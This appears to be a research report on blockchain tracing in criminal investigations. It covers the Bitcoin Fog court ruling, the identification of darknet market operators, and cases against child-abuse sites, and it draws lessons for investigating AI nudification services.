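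Filtering can remove genuine payments. In one earlier study, 13 of 20 ransomware families had no payments in the expected ranges, so the method could not produce an estimate for them. Filtering is easier for a service that sells packs at a few fixed prices, provided the investigator knows about past discounts and price changes.

The dollar total also depends on which exchange rate the researcher picks. Nine of the 12 studies used the rate on the day of each payment, which comes closest to what the payer spent. Two used the rate on a single later date, so their totals include any change in bitcoin's price since the payment.

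Filtering cannot make up for addresses that nobody has found. Gomez and colleagues measured this gap for DeadBolt, ransomware that attacks network storage devices. Two search engines that scan the internet recorded 4,997 of its payment addresses, but victims had paid into only 34 of them. The co-spend heuristic found no other addresses, and the payments totaled about $63,000.

DeadBolt was unusual in publishing a victim's decryption key on the blockchain once the victim had paid. By working back from these keys, the researchers found what may be nearly all of the payments. These totaled $2.47 million, 39 times the first estimate. The two search engines had captured only 2.6% of the payments.

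An investigator who makes one test purchase from a nudification service is probably in a worse position than this, with one address instead of 34 and no published keys to reveal the rest. Among the 141 criminal groups in the researchers' data, the median number of known starting addresses was also one. For 40% of the groups, the co-spend heuristic found no further addresses, and the researchers suspect that many criminals deliberately avoid it. Fourteen groups appeared to have earned less than $20 each, which is hard to believe.

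Gomez and colleagues warn that a low estimate can make a criminal group look unimportant and lead police to focus elsewhere. They recommend also checking other measures, such as how many samples of a group's malware are in circulation. For a nudification service, the closest equivalent might be its web traffic. If a site has a million visitors a month and a trace shows $500 of sales, the trace has probably missed most of the sales.

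### The Bitcoin Fog ruling

The main American ruling on this evidence is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov in April 2021 as the alleged operator of Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that launched long before the AI trade existed. Accounts of how much the mixer handled range from $336 million to $400 million. The government's experts used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software, to assign more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog, then traced money between the mixer, several darknet markets and Sterlingov.

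Reactor grouped the addresses using the co-spend heuristic, patterns of behaviour such as peeling chains, and outside information such as leaked data, court documents and exchange records. Analysts could see how much of a cluster rested on each. According to FinIntegrity, the co-spend heuristic accounted for the whole cluster for Sheep Market, one of the darknet markets in the case. Anyone with a copy of the blockchain can repeat co-spend clustering, whereas the rules about behaviour are Chainalysis's own.

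The defence asked Judge Randolph Moss to keep Reactor out of the trial. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert evidence to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied. Following the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges usually consider whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the relevant field accepts it. The defence argued that Reactor had not been peer-reviewed and had no known error rate.

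Moss heard experts from both sides over the summer of 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that he admitted the evidence in a series of rulings from the bench and explained why in a written opinion of 29 February 2024, where he called the software "highly reliable" and, if anything, conservative. *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Money Laundering News, gives a fuller account of his reasons.

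Much of the support came from the government's two expert witnesses. Luke Scholl of the FBI, who had used Reactor since 2016, testified that the records exchanges produced in response to legal demands consistently matched Reactor's labels, and that this happened daily. Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis said that the software tends to leave out addresses when their attribution is uncertain. The exchange records are good evidence about labels on exchanges, but weaker evidence about labels on criminal services, which don't answer legal demands.

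The government also had a review by a cooperating defendant, who found that 99.9146% of a set of clustered addresses were correct. That is about nine errors per 10,000 addresses, below the maximum of 50 that the Delft researchers' figure implies. But the review covered only addresses already in a cluster, so it could find those that didn't belong there but could not show how many Reactor had missed.

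The undercover payments seem more persuasive because agents had sent money through Bitcoin Fog themselves and knew which service they were dealing with. Reactor attributed the addresses correctly, and Scholl confirmed the results by tracing the payments by hand.

In testimony before trial, Sterlingov accepted that Reactor had correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts. This supports the government's trace but doesn't settle who ran the mixer, because a customer who had withdrawn coins from it would have similar links. Police would face the same problem if they traced money from a nudification service, because an affiliate's account would show regular payments from the service, just as the operator's would.

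On the four factors, Moss found that others could test Reactor's results and had done so, by hand and with a competitor's software, which gave similar but slightly different clusters. Nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor itself, but academics had widely approved the methods behind it, especially the co-spend heuristic. He also noted that police and banks used Reactor extensively.

Fortune called some of this logic circular, and the criticism seems fair for the last factor. Many police forces buy the tool because they find it useful, but that is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test of its labels. A buyer that never sees the true list of a service's addresses would have trouble noticing an error.

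The error rate was the hardest of the four factors for the government because Chainalysis had never compiled one. Moss relied instead on the software's caution and on the absence of false positives in the evidence before him. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* points to the committee note on the recently amended Rule 702, which advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. The Delft results later supported Moss on both points, showing few false positives and a great many missing addresses. Another judge could now ask for such figures.

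### The verdict and the appeal

On 12 March 2024 a jury found Sterlingov guilty on all counts, including conspiracy to launder money and running an unlicensed money transmitting business. The court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. Announcing the sentence, the Justice Department said the trial had demonstrated that police can identify the owner of a bitcoin address by analysing the blockchain. But the jury also heard about materials found in Sterlingov's possession, posts on online forums and an analysis of internet addresses. Moss had noted that Reactor was important to the case but not its only basis.

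The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard Sterlingov's appeal in May 2026. Most of the argument was about venue, meaning whether prosecutors had shown enough of a connection to Washington to try him there. The defence said that he had not run Bitcoin Fog, and that it had operated abroad in any case.

The court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer reliable enough. The ruling doesn't necessarily endorse Reactor, because Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory that global crypto services fall under DC law* reports that the forensic dispute at the hearing concerned the FBI's "IP overlap" analysis, which looks for accounts used from the same internet address.

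Moss's ruling therefore remains the most detailed judicial treatment of the clustering itself. Other federal judges can follow it but don't have to, and it concerns one company's software, used on a very large bitcoin service. A prosecutor relying on a cluster of USDT addresses on Tron would have to defend different methods, because the co-spend heuristic, which Moss found to have the strongest academic support, doesn't work there.

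### The argument over secret software

The defence also complained more broadly that Chainalysis had helped convict Sterlingov with a product that outsiders could not inspect. His lawyer, Tor Ekeland, said that the company could neither state its error rate nor point to peer-reviewed research that supported its accuracy. He also said there was no evidence that his client had ever operated Bitcoin Fog. Accounting Today's *Wall Street-Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial* reports that Chainalysis resisted requests for its source code and for testimony from its executives, accused the defence team of harassment and asked Moss to hold them in contempt.

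Chainalysis defended Reactor's reliability in court and treated the code as a trade secret, but it did discuss terms for access. When the defence named Bryan Bishop as a source code expert, Chainalysis (2023) filed a response with a proposed protective order to govern the code.

The government also wanted secrecy because it feared that if Sterlingov personally saw in detail how investigators cluster addresses, the information would help people avoid detection. The court took this concern seriously in its order, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. The court described a cat-and-mouse game in which each disclosure raises the stakes, and noted that tracing companies had already had to respond to the spread of CoinJoin. Moss also found that the defence as a whole had received extensive information about how Reactor works and had been able to check its results.

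Sterlingov's defence had trouble finding an expert from inside the industry. Mastercard, which owned the rival tracing company CipherTrace, withdrew the testimony of the CipherTrace expert who was to appear for him. Few people outside such companies have worked with commercial clustering data, so a defendant who wants to challenge it has few experts to choose from.

Seeing the evidence for each address would probably help a defendant more than seeing the source code. The code would show Reactor's rules, but not how often they give the wrong answer. Lubbertsen and colleagues measured that without the code, by comparing labels with seized records. In a particular case, the most useful disclosure would be the rule or document that placed the relevant address in the cluster. If the address was included because of co-spending, a defence expert can check that on the public blockchain within minutes.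 If it was included because of a behavioural pattern or a tip from another company's database, the expert needs Chainalysis to explain it.

This kind of challenge usually comes late, if at all. Investigators use clusters long before trial to justify search warrants, which require only probable cause under American law. Norton Rose Fulbright quotes a federal appeals court as saying it has never required the evidence behind a warrant always to meet the *Daubert* standard. Police could therefore search the home of somebody who had paid one of the 50 wrongly labelled addresses without any judge having examined the tool's accuracy. If the search led to no charges, that accuracy would not be tested at trial either.

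## What identified the operators of darknet markets?

A darknet market is a website where many sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. People can reach it only through software such as Tor, which hides the locations of the site and its visitors. The market usually holds each buyer's cryptocurrency until the goods arrive, then pays the seller and keeps a commission. Police have been looking for the operators of these markets much longer than for the operators of AI abuse services.

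In most of the large cases, the first lead was an operator's careless email or a server that police had copied. Investigators usually traced payments later, to confirm the suspect and show what he had earned. Tracing played a larger role at Wall Street Market, and probably at Dream Market.

| Market | First break | What tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road (2013) | Forum posts, one with the founder's personal email address | Proof that about 700,000 bitcoin went from the market to his laptop |
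| AlphaBay (2017) | The founder's personal email address in the market's automatic messages | Links from the market to his exchange accounts, bank accounts and property |
| Hansa (2017) | A development server with chat logs that named the operators | The market's new location after the operators moved it |
| Wall Street Market (2019) | A payment server in the Netherlands | The name of one of the three operators, and a link to an earlier market |
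| Hydra (2022) | A tip that the servers might be in Germany | Estimates of the market's size, and addresses for a sanctions list |
| Incognito Market (2024) | Unclear, but police searched its servers | Payments from the operator's wallet to accounts in his own name |
| Archetyp (2025) | Not public | Unknown, since the market took only Monero |
| Dream Market (closed 2019, arrest 2026) | Probably the movement of old commissions in 2022 | A link from those coins to gold sent to the suspect's home |

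### Careless emails and copied servers

Gary Alford, a US tax investigator, came across Ross Ulbricht in 2013 by searching the web for the earliest mentions of Silk Road. A user called "altoid" promoted the market on a forum in January 2011 and later that year posted a job advert that gave Ulbricht's personal Gmail address. Separately, the FBI obtained a copy of the market's server in Iceland. Agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library in October 2013, while his laptop was logged in as the market's administrator.

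The bitcoin evidence against Ross Ulbricht came at his trial. Ilhwan Yum, a former FBI agent, compared the addresses on the seized Silk Road servers with those on Ulbricht's laptop. He found that about 700,000 bitcoin, worth $13.4 million when they moved, had gone from the market to Ulbricht. Yum had the addresses at both ends before he started tracing, so he didn't have to guess who owned them.

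Alexandre Cazes, who founded AlphaBay, made a mistake similar to Ulbricht's. In late 2014 the market sent new forum members a welcome email whose header contained his personal Hotmail address, which he had once posted with his real name on a French computing forum. In their forfeiture complaint, US prosecutors described tracing bitcoin from AlphaBay to exchange accounts, and on to bank accounts and property that Cazes and his wife held. Cazes died in a Thai cell a week after his arrest in July 2017 and could not be tried, so prosecutors used the trace mainly to recover the money.

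Dutch police identified Hansa's operators from chat logs. Officers told *Wired* in 2018 that a security company had tipped them off about a development server in the Netherlands, where they found the logs and the two operators' names. The operators then moved the market and police lost sight of it. The logs also contained a bitcoin address, and when a payment left that address in April 2017, tracing software showed the coins going to a payment processor. The processor told police that the recipient was a hosting company in Lithuania. Tracing thus led police to the market's new server after they already had the operators' names.

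Hydra, a Russian-language market, was the largest darknet market when German police seized its servers and 543 bitcoin in April 2022. The police had spent months working out which company hosted it, and they did not name its operators at the time. The US Justice Department charged a Russian man with running the servers, and a Russian court sentenced another man to life in 2024 for organising the market. Tracing was more useful for measuring Hydra than for finding anyone. The US Treasury estimated that 86% of the illicit bitcoin that Russian exchanges received directly in 2019 came from Hydra.

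The US Department of Justice charged Rui-Siang Lin with running Incognito Market from October 2020. FBI agents had searched the market's servers and followed cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to its administrator to web domains and an exchange account, both under Lin's real name. He pleaded guilty in December 2024. It's unclear from this whether the servers or the payments led agents to him first.

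### How payments named a Wall Street Market operator

Wall Street Market opened in October 2016 and by April 2019 advertised 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers. FBI agent Leroy Shelton described the investigation in an affidavit attached to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019).

In April 2018 the Dutch authorities copied a server that seemed to handle the market's cryptocurrency. A settings file on it listed the internet addresses of the other servers, which helped the German federal police, the BKA, to copy the market's database. The database held conversations between three administrators, who called themselves coder, TheOne and Kronos. It also showed that they split the income equally each month.

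Police found two of the three through their internet connections. Tibo Lousee, the coder, used a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, but he kept working when it sometimes dropped out. This exposed a mobile internet stick registered under what looked like a false name. In February 2019 a surveillance team located the stick at his home and workplace. Jonathan Kalla, who was Kronos, also used a VPN, and his home internet connected to it at roughly the same times that someone used it to reach the administrators' part of the site.

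Police reached TheOne through a wallet they linked to his PGP key, the public half of an encryption key that lets other people send him private messages. Darknet users tend to keep one key for years because it assures their contacts that they are still dealing with the same person. The BKA found TheOne's key in the market's database and also in the records police had seized from Hansa. There it belonged to a user called dudebuy, who had given Hansa a wallet for refunds.

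A US postal inspector traced bitcoin from the refund wallet through another wallet and then a mixer. On 15 October 2016, some of it was used to pay a digital marketing company through a bitcoin payment processor. The processor's records listed the buyer as Martin Frost, with an email address that the BKA said belonged to Klaus-Martin Frost.

The inspector also looked at purchases from a video game company for accounts with Frost's email address. One wallet had paid for two of these accounts and later received money from the refund wallet. Another had paid for a third account and later received money from the wallets that collected the administrators' commissions. Because the purchases came first, the argument assumes that the wallets still had the same owner when the market's money arrived. This seems reasonable, but Shelton gives no dates for the later payments, and the longer the gap, the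 weaker the argument.

The ledger also linked Wall Street Market to an older market. German Plaza Market closed in May 2016 in an exit scam, in which its operators shut the site and kept their users' money. The refund wallet had received about 3,374 bitcoin that seemed to come from that market. In August it paid an intermediate wallet, which sent four payments to Wall Street Market in September. These were the earliest transactions that investigators could find for the new site. The investigators concluded that the same people ran both markets. Kalla admitted this after his arrest, which is much stronger confirmation than a second trace would have been.

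Payment analysis pointed to Frost, but it relied heavily on other sources. Commercial software supplied the labels for both markets, and the Delft researchers later found that such labels are rarely wrong. Hansa's records tied the refund wallet to TheOne, and companies that had sold Frost ordinary things supplied his name. Shelton writes that the inspector managed to "de-mix" the payments but doesn't explain how, so a reader of the affidavit can't check that step. The commission payments are the strongest part of the trace, because they connect Frost's email address to the market's income even without the PGP key. A Frankfurt court convicted all three men in 2021.

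### Coins that moved years later

Dream Market ran from 2013 to 2019. Courts convicted several of its staff, including Gal Vallerius, a Frenchman known as OxyMonster. He had posted a bitcoin address for tips, and a US drug enforcement agent found that 15 of the 17 payments out of that address went to wallets Vallerius controlled on a bitcoin trading site. Nobody identified the main administrator, "Speedstepper", and the market left millions of dollars of commissions in its wallets when it closed.

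According to the IRS's *German citizen charged with laundering funds linked to prominent darknet marketplace* (2026), the coins stayed there until November and December 2022, when somebody moved them into new wallets. Moving them required the original secret keys. Prosecutors allege that in August 2023 Owe Martin Andresen bought gold bars with this money through a cryptocurrency company in Atlanta and had the sellers ship them to his home in Germany. Police arrested him in May 2026 and found about $1.7 million of gold in searches.

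Andresen has not been convicted, and prosecutors haven't said outright how they first identified him. If their account is right, he waited more than three years and then had gold delivered to his own address. He is charged with laundering the money, not with running the market. That seems sensible, because having the keys in 2022 is good evidence of who owned the coins then, but a former colleague could have had the same keys.

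Police can re-examine old blockchain transactions when their tools improve. In 2020, US investigators reviewed Silk Road's transactions and found 54 previously undetected transfers. These led them to a hacker who had stolen from the market and to 69,370 bitcoin, then worth about $1 billion. A small AI service would leave far less money to find, but its payments would stay on the ledger just as long.

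### A market that took only Monero

Archetyp took payment only in Monero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *One of longest-running drug marketplaces Archetyp Market shut down*. Monero is a privacy coin, so police could not simply add up the market's sales or follow commissions from wallet to wallet, as they had at Wall Street Market. They still closed it, and between 11 and 13 June 2025 about 300 officers in five countries arrested the administrator, a German living in Spain, and seven other people. The administrator confessed in a Frankfurt court in September 2026, according to ntv's *Betreiber des größten Darknet-Drogenmarkts gesteht vor Gericht* (2026).

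Official accounts credit financial tracing as well as digital evidence. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, attributes the identifications to international cooperation and to "financial tracking and digital evidence analysis" in its announcement *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). Europol, the EU's police agency, referred to "tracing financial flows" in a statement that SecurityWeek quotes.

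Neither agency has said which money it followed. Investigators may have looked at how the operators paid for servers, or at what they bought after swapping their Monero for something else. Neither would require reading Monero's ledger. The phrase may also refer mostly to bank records. The Archetyp case is therefore good evidence that a Monero-only service can be closed, but very weak evidence that anyone traced Monero.

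Police also seized €7.8 million in assets, a lot compared with what Archetyp's operators may have earned. Investigators put the market's turnover at about €330 million. If Archetyp charged the same 2% to 5% commission as Wall Street Market, its operators would have earned between €6.6 million and €16.5 million. Some of the seized assets may have belonged to the sellers police arrested.

### What closures did to trade

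Closing a market has usually reduced trade only briefly. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 closures between 2011 and 2019, of which police raids caused nine and exit scams twelve. It uses 133 million bitcoin transactions labelled by Chainalysis, where some of the researchers worked. After a closure, total trade on all the markets took nine days on average to recover, with a median of three.

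The researchers also estimated how many regular users would have come back if the market had stayed open. Five days after a closure, the number trading on another market was 85% of that estimate. About two thirds of the people who moved chose the same new market, typically the one with the most trade. The median user who moved had sent and received $3,883 in total, compared with $387 for the median user who did not. Closures therefore mostly deterred occasional users.

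These figures may understate how many people moved. A "user" in the data is a cluster, so someone who returned with a new wallet would look like a different person. Anyone who switched to Monero would seem to have stopped trading.

The number of darknet sellers fell sharply and did not recover after police closed AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017. Dutch police had secretly run Hansa for a month before it closed, and they recorded the activity of many users who had moved there from AlphaBay. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks* (dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2024) separated buyers from sellers by their patterns of payment. For example, it counted users as sellers only if they had received at least three times as much as they sent. It found that the number of buyers also fell sharply after the operation but soon returned to its earlier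 level. The number of sellers active on several markets at once fell by 99% by the end of March 2018 and stayed low.

The police trick probably had some effect on this, but it may not be the only cause. Hydra came to dominate the trade in the following years, and sellers have less reason to be on several markets when one has most of the customers. Sellers may also have moved to Monero, which the data leave out. One author worked for Chainalysis, and the study misses whatever its labels miss.

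Some trade can continue without a market. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, identified 137,667 pairs of market users who repeatedly sent each other bitcoin directly, $1.5 billion in all. When a market closed, these pairs kept sending each other bitcoin almost as before, while more casual pairs stopped at once. The researchers could not tell which payments were purchases, so the pairs may include friends or business partners. A nudification service with regular customers on Telegram could probably keep them if it lost its website.

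Closing a market gives police its records, which they can use to look for its sellers and customers. Data from Wall Street Market helped to identify suspects in an operation that led to 179 arrests, according to CyberAlert's *International sting against Dark Web Vendors leads to 179 arrests*. In November 2026, Europol announced 354 arrests of buyers and sellers in 14 countries over 18 months (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Police were looking for people who had used forums, private shops and five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*).

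The 354 arrests are few compared with the size of the markets. Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, so even if everyone arrested had traded there, police would have arrested about one user in 1,700.

### What carries over to a small AI service

Customers of AI abuse services can probably switch suppliers even faster than drug buyers, who have to trust a stranger to send the right drug. Someone who wants a fake nude needs only a site that works, and ISD found 181 of them. Closing one site is unlikely to reduce the trade much unless its operator also runs many of the others.

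The servers of nudification sites should be easier to find than those of darknet markets. Silk Road and Hansa were hidden behind Tor, and police needed a mistake or a tip to locate them. Most nudification sites are on the open web, so police can ask the hosting company or domain registrar who pays for the site.

A small team leaves fewer internal records. A second US Department of Justice *Criminal Complaint* (2019), against a Wall Street Market moderator, describes markets with administrators, moderators to settle disputes and publicists to promote the site. They have to talk to each other and get paid, and any of them may confess, as Kalla did. A nudification service might have only one or two people, with nobody else to pay and perhaps nobody to betray them. But a person working alone has to do the early advertising himself, which is how Ulbricht came to post his own email address.

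Tracing can identify an operator even when the sums are small. The payments that identified Frost were for marketing and computer games. The operator of an AI service has to pay for computing power, domain names and advertising. If he pays from the wallet that collects his income, police may get his name from a seller's records without finding an exchange account. The main difficulty is persuading police to investigate. The Wall Street Market investigation took nearly two years and involved three countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace*. Few police forces would put that much work into a service like WormGPT, which took in perhaps $10,000 in eight weeks.

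AI abuse services ship no goods, so investigators lose a source of evidence that has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. In one Wall Street Market case, postal inspectors investigated a package of fentanyl nasal spray that had killed someone in Florida, and learned that similar packages were going elsewhere. When police searched the seller's home, they found a list of customers' addresses. Hansa's buyers had also entered delivery addresses for their drugs. Customers download AI images, so there is no parcel to intercept and they never have to give an address.

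The customer of a nudification service does have to upload a photograph, though. If police seize the server and the service has kept the uploads, they may find the picture stored with his login and internet address. The person in the picture may recognise it and, if it was never public, may be able to say who had a copy.

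## How were the operators and customers of child abuse sites found?

Several websites have sold CSAM for cryptocurrency, much as nudification services sell credits. Customers typically paid less than $200 at a time, gave no name and received only files, so payment records mattered more to police than they had on drug markets.

Tracing has worked better against these sites' customers than against their operators, because many customers paid directly from an exchange account. To find operators, police have usually needed something else as well, such as a badly configured server or a hosting bill. The main cases have reached very different stages:

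| Case | Operator | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome to Video (closed 2018) | Convicted in South Korea, also indicted in the US | 337 arrested and charged |
| Dark Scandals (2020) | Indicted in the US | 303 exchange accounts in a forfeiture claim |
| Uzbek case (2024–2025) | Suspect detained | Unidentified |
| Network with an alleged administrator in Brazil (2025) | Suspect arrested | Over 350,000 registered, most of whom did not pay |
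| Operation Alice (2026) | Suspect wanted on an international warrant | 440 identified |

### The operator of Welcome to Video

Welcome to Video ran on Tor from about June 2015 to March 2018. Customers opened an account with only a username and password, then spent points on downloads. They could buy points with bitcoin or earn them by uploading material or recruiting other customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2019) reports at least 7,300 payments, worth over $370,000 at the time. That is about $50 a payment and $11,000 a month, which a small AI service could plausibly earn.

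The site gave each account its own bitcoin address, creating more than 1.3 million in all. Fewer than one in 100 can have received any money. Analysts could still group many of the addresses once the operator collected the money.

Andy Greenberg, a reporter who has written a book about cryptocurrency investigations, told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, how the case began. Britain's National Crime Agency had found the site on the computer of a man it had charged with other offences. In July 2017 Jonathan Levin, a co-founder of Chainalysis, visited the agency and suggested putting one of the site's addresses into Reactor. This produced a rough map of the site's finances, which showed hundreds of wallets paying in and money leaving for two exchanges in South Korea and one in China.

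Agents from the criminal investigation branch of the IRS, the US tax authority, then took on the case. They noticed that Welcome to Video gave no refunds and had no sellers apart from its owner, so any money leaving it had to be the owner's. At a darknet market, most of the money that leaves belongs to sellers. A nudification service is more like Welcome to Video in this respect, although some of its outgoing payments may go to affiliates.

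Accounts differ on what led investigators to the owner. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide*, Don Fort, who ran the IRS branch, said his agents had located the server and identified the administrator by tracing bitcoin.

One of Fort's agents swore to a different account of how investigators found the server in the forfeiture complaint, which the department released on the same day. On 1 September 2017 investigators looked at the source code of the site's homepage, which any visitor could do from the browser's menu, and found that the site had failed to conceal its server's IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. The address belonged to a South Korean telecoms company, and investigators later confirmed that it served the home of Jong Woo Son.

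The payments also led to Son. KVIA's *How Bitcoin transactions were used to track down the 23-year-old South Korean*, a CNN report on the criminal indictment, describes three undercover payments to the site, one in September 2017 and two in February 2018. Each time, the coins later moved to an account registered with Son's name, phone number and email address.

According to Greenberg, the agents had already requested the operator's exchange records when they found the IP address. So they had used the payments to work out which exchanges to ask. They then located the server from the IP address and identified the operator from the exchange records, which arrived later. Fort was right that tracing helped to identify the operator, but nothing in the complaint supports his claim that it located the server. Investigators would probably have found Son without the IP address, since he had cashed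 out through accounts in his own name.

The first exchange record led to the wrong person, an older Korean man who, the lead agent thought, didn't look in his photograph like someone running a darknet site. Later records named Son, who was 21 and had the same surname. OSCE explains that Son had opened several accounts with his father's identity. If he had used only that identity, the trace would have led only to his father.

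Korean police searched Son's home on 5 March 2018 and found the server in his bedroom. A Korean court later sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The United States also indicted him and sought his extradition. According to Choi's *Prosecutors Indict Son Jung-woo of 'Welcome to Video' for Hiding Bitcoin*, Son's father reported him to Korean prosecutors in May 2020, a week before the first extradition hearing, for hiding the proceeds, hoping that a new case would keep his son in Korea.

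In 2022, prosecutors in Seoul charged Son Jung-woo with concealing criminal proceeds. They alleged that he converted about 400 million won of bitcoin (roughly $330,000) to cash through several cryptocurrency accounts and moved it into his father's bank account, according to Choi, in *Prosecution Adds Charges of Concealing Criminal Proceeds and Gambling Against Son Jung-woo*. That is close to the total value of customers' payments.

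### The customers of Welcome to Video

Investigators found customers by tracing payments back from the site. The site had made this easy by directing customers to particular exchanges, including one in the United States. Many bought bitcoin there and sent it straight to the site, so the exchange's records could be used to identify them. Agents sent legal demands to the exchanges and received hundreds of names.

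At that stage, the only evidence against most of these people was a payment. The agents began with a man in Washington, partly because a suspect there would let prosecutors bring the whole case in that city. In October 2017, officers seized his devices as he returned from abroad and found CSAM on them. He died by suicide two days later. A second user also died by suicide after a search, so a wrong label could do irreversible harm.

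Officers next searched the home of a school administrator in Georgia. The lead agent told Greenberg that as officers separated the man's children from their parents, he hoped the tracing had led them to the right person. Officers seized the man's computers, and prosecutors later charged him. Investigators said he admitted to abusing pupils.

Rhysider asks whether a payment is enough to justify such a search, since Son could have used the same wallet for an innocent business, such as web design. That risk was small here because the site sold only downloads, and customers could not spend their points anywhere else. A payment would be much weaker evidence if it went to a general image editor that can also undress people in photographs, because most of the editor's customers may have bought something legal.

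After seizing the server, investigators could check their findings against its records, which generally showed which customer had made which payment and what he had downloaded. The separate addresses had made the site harder to trace from outside, but now they made each customer easier to identify, because each address was tied to only one username.

The forfeiture complaint covers 24 accounts, held at three exchanges, that had paid the site. Prosecutors matched all of them to usernames. This was easy for five customers, who had typed their username, or a request that included it, into the payment memo. One account had paid for four usernames, and one customer had opened a second account because he had forgotten his password. The Justice Department pointed out that a million addresses gave the site capacity for a million users, but the number of people was probably much lower because one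 person could have several usernames.

Four of the 24 accounts had no registered name. For these, investigators had to rely on an email address, a phone number or the locations of log-ins. One user opened an account, put money in it and paid the site within about two hours, then never logged in again. Another seems to have incriminated himself by asking investigators, after they froze his account, whether they had done so because he had received a video.

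The complaint mentions searches of three account holders' homes or devices, and officers found CSAM in each search. This is good evidence that the traces were accurate, though prosecutors had no reason to include a search that found nothing.

Investigators found one customer through login records rather than by tracing payments. Someone had been posting messages offering technical help on the site, and agents suspected a second administrator. They found a similar email address in the records of BTC-e, an exchange that US authorities had shut down. Nine of the account's ten logins came through VPNs, and the other came from a home in Texas. The investigators concluded that the man who lived there, a Border Patrol agent, was a customer who was tricking other users into giving him their passwords. He was in custody awaiting trial when the Justice Department announced the case.

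The department sent leads to 38 countries. By October 2019, police around the world had arrested and charged 337 people, 223 of them South Korean, and had rescued at least 23 children. The announcement names 36 of the users. Thirteen had been sentenced, eight had pleaded guilty and were apparently awaiting sentencing, and 15 had only been arrested or charged. The sentences ranged from 91 days in jail to 22 years in prison, the longest for a British man who had also committed rape. Many customers received much longer sentences than the operator.

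The 337 arrests amount to one for every 22 payments, a far higher rate than police have managed against drug buyers. Some of those arrested may never have paid, because users could also earn points by uploading. Police would have needed the server's records or some other source to find them, since tracing only identifies people who paid. One customer, a former federal agent, challenged the tracing and lost. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in payments on a public blockchain.

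### From one site to another

A customer's exchange account can also reveal other services he has paid. Investigators reviewed the cryptocurrency records of a Welcome to Video customer in Washington and found that in March 2016 he had paid 0.15 bitcoin to a site they didn't know about. The site, Dark Scandals, had sold CSAM and recordings of sexual assaults on Tor and the open web since 2012.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2020), Dark Scandals published a bitcoin address in November 2013 and later added two more, plus one on Ethereum. Because there were only four addresses, anyone could follow most of the site's income without clustering. Investigators made two undercover payments, then traced payments to the site back to 303 accounts at eight exchanges.

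Prosecutors counted about 1,650 deposits totalling 188.66 bitcoin, plus a small amount of ether. They valued the bitcoin at $1.6 million using the price on 1 March 2020, but most customers had paid years earlier, when bitcoin was much cheaper. Most of the payments that the complaint describes individually were worth $55 to $190, and 1,650 deposits of that size would total about $90,000 to $310,000. OSCE gives $1.6 million as the value when customers paid, which seems to be a mistake. The $1.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what the operator would have had if he had kept all the coins, but it greatly overstates what customers spent.

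Many of the accounts seem to have existed only to pay this site. In one case the owner opened the account, funded it 25 minutes later, paid about an hour after that and apparently did nothing else with it. Such an account is strong evidence of intent, since its owner can hardly claim that the payment got mixed up with ordinary trading. Other accounts had also paid darknet markets. One account number appears in both the Dark Scandals and the Welcome to Video complaints.

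Identity checks had failed in some cases. The complaint lists 15 accounts with incomplete or invalid documents, about 5% of the 303 accounts. Prosecutors offered these only as examples, so the true share may be higher.

A forfeiture claim is a civil case against property, so it doesn't charge the account holders with a crime. Prosecutors did indict the alleged administrator on nine counts. They say he created the first bitcoin address and paid American companies to host the open-web site. The complaint doesn't explain how they first learned his name, but they could plausibly have learned it from hosting bills.

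### Hosting bills and small sums

In Uzbekistan, cryptocurrency payments for web hosting helped identify a suspect. Interpol had told the authorities that somebody in the country had been running more than 1,000 webpages with CSAM for several years. OSCE reports that the hosting company was in Lithuania and the operator had paid it in cryptocurrency through a payment processor. Investigators combined the transaction records with data from the national internet provider, which led them to a man in the Bukhara region. They monitored his internet traffic, then searched his home.

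A wallet on one of his devices had received more than 18 payments between January 2024 and February 2025, totalling a little over 4,500 USDT. Two payments from the wallet, totalling 947.50 USDT, had gone to the processor for hosting. Together, these records linked the man who received the money to the websites' bills, which is stronger evidence than the incoming or outgoing payments alone. Police also seized the remaining 718 USDT.

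The incoming payments seem to be weaker evidence of regular sales than OSCE suggests. They ranged from 67 to 947 USDT, whereas OSCE elsewhere cites a Chainalysis finding that CSAM subscriptions typically cost under $100 a month. Some of the payments may have been transfers from a partner who dealt with customers. Nobody has publicly identified the senders.

The sums were tiny compared with those in the darknet market cases, but tracing them was still useful. An AI service would probably have larger bills to trace, since generating images takes much more computing power than storing them.

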